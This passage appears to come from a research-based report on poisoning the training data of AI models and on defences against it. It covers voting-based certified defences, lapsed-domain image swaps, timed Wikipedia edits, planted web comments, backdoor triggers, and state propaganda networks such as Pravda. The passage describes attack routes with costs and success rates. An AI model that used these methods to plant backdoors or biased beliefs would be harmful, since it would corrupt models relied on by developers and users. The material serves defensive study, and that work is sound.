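| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Colour photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Colour photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Colour photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples, and the guarantee comfortably covers 250 poisoned items. For colour photographs, using more models weakened the defence because the models became too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

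The method does much better if the developer trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures and use the labels from its own part. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the colour photographs was 89.0%, and the method tolerated 392 changed labels.

The guarantee extends to backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by assigning each item to several models in a carefully arranged way. A much larger improvement may not be possible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, voting among separately trained models is already within a constant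 factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as little data as possible.

Large language models need far too much data for this to be practical. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens behind Souly and colleagues' largest model among 500 models, each would get 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Models that small would take little computing power to train but would write very poor text. To give all 500 the original size and amount of data, the developer would need 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computing power, and would have to run every user's question through all 500 models.

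Large voting margins are also hard to get for text, because the models would have to vote on each token and there are often several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. With 500 models, a single vote for a different token would break the guarantee against 250 poisoned documents.

The number of models also has to grow with the number of poisoned documents. Tolerating 25,000 of them would take at least 50,000 models. Vetting could help by keeping the number of poisoned documents admitted low, and the combination might work for a small classifier, such as a spam filter. But the method does not protect against subliminal learning when a biased model wrote the entire dataset, since every part would contain that model's output.

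## Measurements of image datasets, Wikipedia and the open web

Voting among separately trained models can tolerate a few hundred poisoned items at best, so it matters how many an outsider could place in a real dataset. Researchers have measured this for lists of image links, Wikipedia and comments on ordinary web pages. They used public records, simulations and a few domain names they bought, and did not poison any public source.

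### Image lists whose contents can change

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets that listed image addresses instead of including the images. In 2022 they checked which of the domain names in those addresses had lapsed and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of these datasets for less than $60 a year. LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% of it is about 40,000 images.

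Older lists had a larger share of their images on lapsed domains. The share was 6.5% for PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, and 0.71% for LAION-400M, which came out in 2021. COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 on the day it came out, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the images.

An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, recorded the requests for the missing images, and answered each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that a dishonest owner could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found only one, owned by a speculator who was serving an advertisement in place of every image.

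Someone who buys a lapsed domain can change the picture but not its caption, which is fixed in the dataset's list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing pictures alone was enough to poison a model that matches pictures with descriptions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 altogether. The attack worked 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a particular picture, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make an image generator's safety filter flag a particular picture as unsuitable. The experiment used only one size of dataset, so it doesn't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset mattered.

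### Hashes and public logs

Checking images against published hashes stops the buyer of a lapsed domain from substituting pictures, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset that Carlini and colleagues checked, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical files, so a user who required a match would have kept a third of the dataset.

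A perceptual hash, which stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would keep many more images. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until it produces the expected perceptual hash, so the check gives little protection against deliberate substitution.

Hashes can reveal a changed image only if they are computed from the image itself and someone checks them. The hashes published with LAION-5B cover the addresses and captions, so they stay the same when an image changes. Two older face datasets had image hashes, but for each, only one of the six most popular download programs could check them.

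Since the first version of the paper, six datasets, including LAION-400M, have added hashes of their images after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also updated the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded, so that it can optionally check the hashes. The $60 attack on LAION-400M should fail against anyone who uses that option. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes. Adding hashes later is less effective because, unless somebody kept the original file, they have to be computed from whatever is at the address now.

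Users still have to trust the maintainer, who could send one company a special list with poisoned images and matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues propose preventing this with a public log of every address with its caption and hash, modelled on the logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Each user could compare its list with the log. Users whose lists match the log have the same dataset, and a user whose list the maintainer has changed will notice the difference.

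This kind of agreement doesn't need an honest majority. Anyone can repeat the comparison, so one careful user can expose a false list even if everyone else is careless or dishonest. The log could also help people find wrong captions and lapsed domains, though somebody would have to look for them.

### Bad edits in Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot of the site. They made no edits, and instead used records of how quickly editors reversed other people's edits between January 2021 and June 2022. Some of their assumptions were conservative, such as allowing only one attempt per article. But they did not account for Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, which they expect would keep a real attack well below 6.5%.

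An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents could succeed well below that figure. If 6.5% of bad edits survive, the attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits for 250 to survive. Editors would probably notice that many in a single day, but the attacker could spread them over several snapshots.

Other languages were often more vulnerable. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages examined, and it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Multilingual training sets also tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

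Holding each snapshot back for review would help considerably. In the historical data, editors reversed about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as many as waiting five minutes. Wikipedia would have to accept only corrections from trusted moderators during this time, or an attacker could use the delay to remove good text.

Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker couldn't predict when to make an edit. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so the random order would protect about 90% of articles from a single bad edit. It would protect fewer if the attacker used Sybil accounts to restore the edit each time it was removed.

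These percentages make review look more reliable than it is, because the data include only edits that somebody eventually reversed, not plausible falsehoods that nobody noticed. A delay gives editors time to find vandalism they can recognise, but it doesn't reduce the common miss rate. It also helps less with articles that few people read.

Wikipedia is a much smaller part of most training sets than it once was. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. Graf and colleagues report that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection. About 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so protecting only Wikipedia's snapshots would leave most of the data unprotected.

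### Comments on other people's pages

Many of those pages accept public comments, so an attacker can add text to them without owning them. To estimate how much of this text could reach a training set, Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive. In their own copies, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3.

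| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The inserted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the overall chance of inclusion is about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's entire contribution, but an attacker could reach that share only by commenting on every page in the archive that has comments.

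An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents at this rate of 0.13%. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, the number would fall to about 6,300, so the 0.13% is not a good measure of how well developers' filters work.

However, the simulation assumed that every website would accept the comment. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had a form that visitors could use without an account, and spam filters and moderators would presumably remove some posts. The researchers tested posting only on private copies of blog software, to avoid harming real sites. Other developers' filters may be stricter or more lenient than Dolma 3's.

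The filters did little to separate poisoned comments from ordinary ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments. The researchers also had an AI model repeatedly revise the poisoned comments to get them past the filters, but they did not survive significantly more often. Both results make sense if the filters respond mainly to the rest of the page. A false claim added below a good article would then have little effect on whether the page passes.

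An attacker could not use advertisements to poison the data. The archived pages contained more than a million advertising slots but no text advertisements, because the content loads only when someone opens the page in a browser.

Some developers have an AI model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed almost all artificial-looking poison. Only 1.2% of the documents with a trigger and gibberish still contained both. When the poison was a trigger followed by a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents. Paraphrasing might therefore stop the backdoor that needs only 250 documents, even if no reviewer noticed it. But 65.3% of claims that one company was better than another survived, because paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning.

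### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues trained models on text of this kind and found that fine-tuning on clean conversations (instruction tuning) removed most of the preference for the favoured company. The table shows the change in that preference, in percentage points relative to an unpoisoned model of the same size, at two contamination rates measured as a share of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
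|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

A hundred times as much poison made almost no difference in the two largest models after tuning. The remaining shifts may be partly noise, because they are small and each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons.

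The poison in the table imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Without the user and assistant labels, it looked more like an ordinary comment and had almost the same effect before tuning. After tuning, its effect in the two largest models was close to zero, at 0.1 and −0.3 points. At least for this kind of preference, the comments that were hardest to spot lost their effect most easily. Commercial models are much larger, though, and other kinds of poison may last longer.

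The paper suggests several defences that are based on where the text came from and don't require anyone to vote on its content. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the main article. They could also compare a page with an earlier copy and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

### Counting websites

Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting only pictures and captions found "on many different websites". They added that an attacker could respond by poisoning more sites, which raises "the same consensus challenges present in distributed systems like blockchains". They left the details to future work, partly because the right rule depends on how a developer uses the data.

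The rule would stop someone who buys a single lapsed domain and puts a new picture there, but it works less well against comments. An attacker can post the same claim under articles on a hundred websites with different, honest owners, and a program that counts websites will count a hundred sources. Developers would have to separate comments from articles before counting sources.

An attacker can also run the websites. In February 2024 a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 sites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. The network, now known as Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles that year. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* counts about 150 sites and reports that they publish little original material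 and instead republish state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers through "seemingly independent websites".

If a developer required a claim to appear on 100 websites, this one network could meet the requirement. The formula Kohli used for AI judges gives a rough estimate of how much evidence the network's agreement provides. If the errors of 150 sites have an average correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1 independent sources. Extra websites, like fake accounts, cost their owner money but provide almost no new evidence.

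### Did the Pravda network change chatbots?

Audits in 2025 disagreed about the network's influence. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and tested the chatbots with 15 false stories from the network.

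A smaller academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots each of 13 questions eight times. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also objected that NewsGuard had grouped answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

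All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites responded to very specific questions, often about details that only those sites had covered. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly unreliable ones. They acknowledge that their study was too small to rule out other explanations.

Other audits also suggest that the choice of questions has a large effect. The research organisation ISD found Russian state-attributed content in 18% of chatbot responses, with just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports a much larger test, which put 6,000 questions to five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives when the questions came from propaganda, and even fewer did for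 ordinary questions about Ukraine.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude and Mistral repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%.

These audits do not show that the network has poisoned anyone's training data, because a chatbot trained entirely on clean data could still repeat false claims from a page it had just found through a web search. NewsGuard's report describes the network's target as "retrieved data". An audit of answers cannot establish the Alliance for Securing Democracy's stronger claim that the articles had entered the training data of major chatbots.

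The distinction matters because a developer can remove a website from search results immediately, without retraining the model, though this may not be enough. When GDI excluded 191 known sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim with the exclusions (10 of 34) as without them (13 of 34), perhaps because other pages carried the same claim. The sample was too small to detect a modest improvement.

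### One source behind many training documents

China provides better evidence that a single source can appear in training data under many names. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open training dataset with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset, contained long passages that matched this news. Only 12% of these documents came from known government or news websites. A program that counted websites would have treated many of the others as independent support for the official wording.

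Commercial models have probably learned from such text too. Given the first half of distinctive official phrases, they completed between 3% and almost 10% correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues trained an open model further on Chinese documents. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less strongly. The model had seen little Chinese before, and the scripted articles came at the end of its pretraining, so the same number scattered through a full training set might have much less effect. The researchers believe this influence has so far been unintentional.

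### Deleted copies and missing sources

Developers usually remove duplicates before training, which destroys much of the information needed for corroboration. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a large open training collection. FineWeb's makers had removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing them across the whole collection would have left 58 million of these articles.

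Deduplication may keep only one copy of a text that forty websites publish in the same month, while an article that one website leaves online for years may appear in the collection many times. The number of remaining copies is therefore a poor guide to how many publishers supported a claim. A developer could count websites before deleting duplicates, but would still have to work out which ones had copied from others. Paraphrased copies would be especially hard to recognise.

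Some independent sources are missing because they have blocked crawlers. Li and colleagues use "state media" broadly, to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among English pages from all these outlets, the share from state-controlled ones rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp increase happened mainly because independent outlets opted out of crawling. Under an older classification of the outlets, the share is 82% instead of 93%.

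State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so other English sources can often contradict them. They made up 17.8% of pages in the Uyghur part of the collection, and more than half of those pages came from state-controlled outlets. Someone seeking independent confirmation in Uyghur would have far fewer sources to check.

A strict corroboration rule would also exclude many true claims. Suppose a developer accepts a claim only if it appears on ten websites. A village council's notice about an unsafe bridge may appear on one site, and a description of a rare disease on two. The rule would reject both but accept a false story that the Pravda network had published on ten sites. Lowering the threshold to two would admit the description of the disease but still exclude the bridge notice, and the network would then need only two sites to get a false story accepted.

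Tracing a claim to its origin is more useful than counting its copies. GDI asked about a false report that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In one answer, Claude repeated the claim but noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. A developer could try to trace claims in training data the same way, but this would be difficult where the copies do not name their source.

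TildeOpen's developers took a simpler approach and excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. To their knowledge, nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before. The filter works however many sites the network runs, if someone has identified them, but it doesn't catch copies elsewhere. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state news were on known government or news sites. If Russian propaganda has spread across the web in the same way, a list of known websites would miss most of it.
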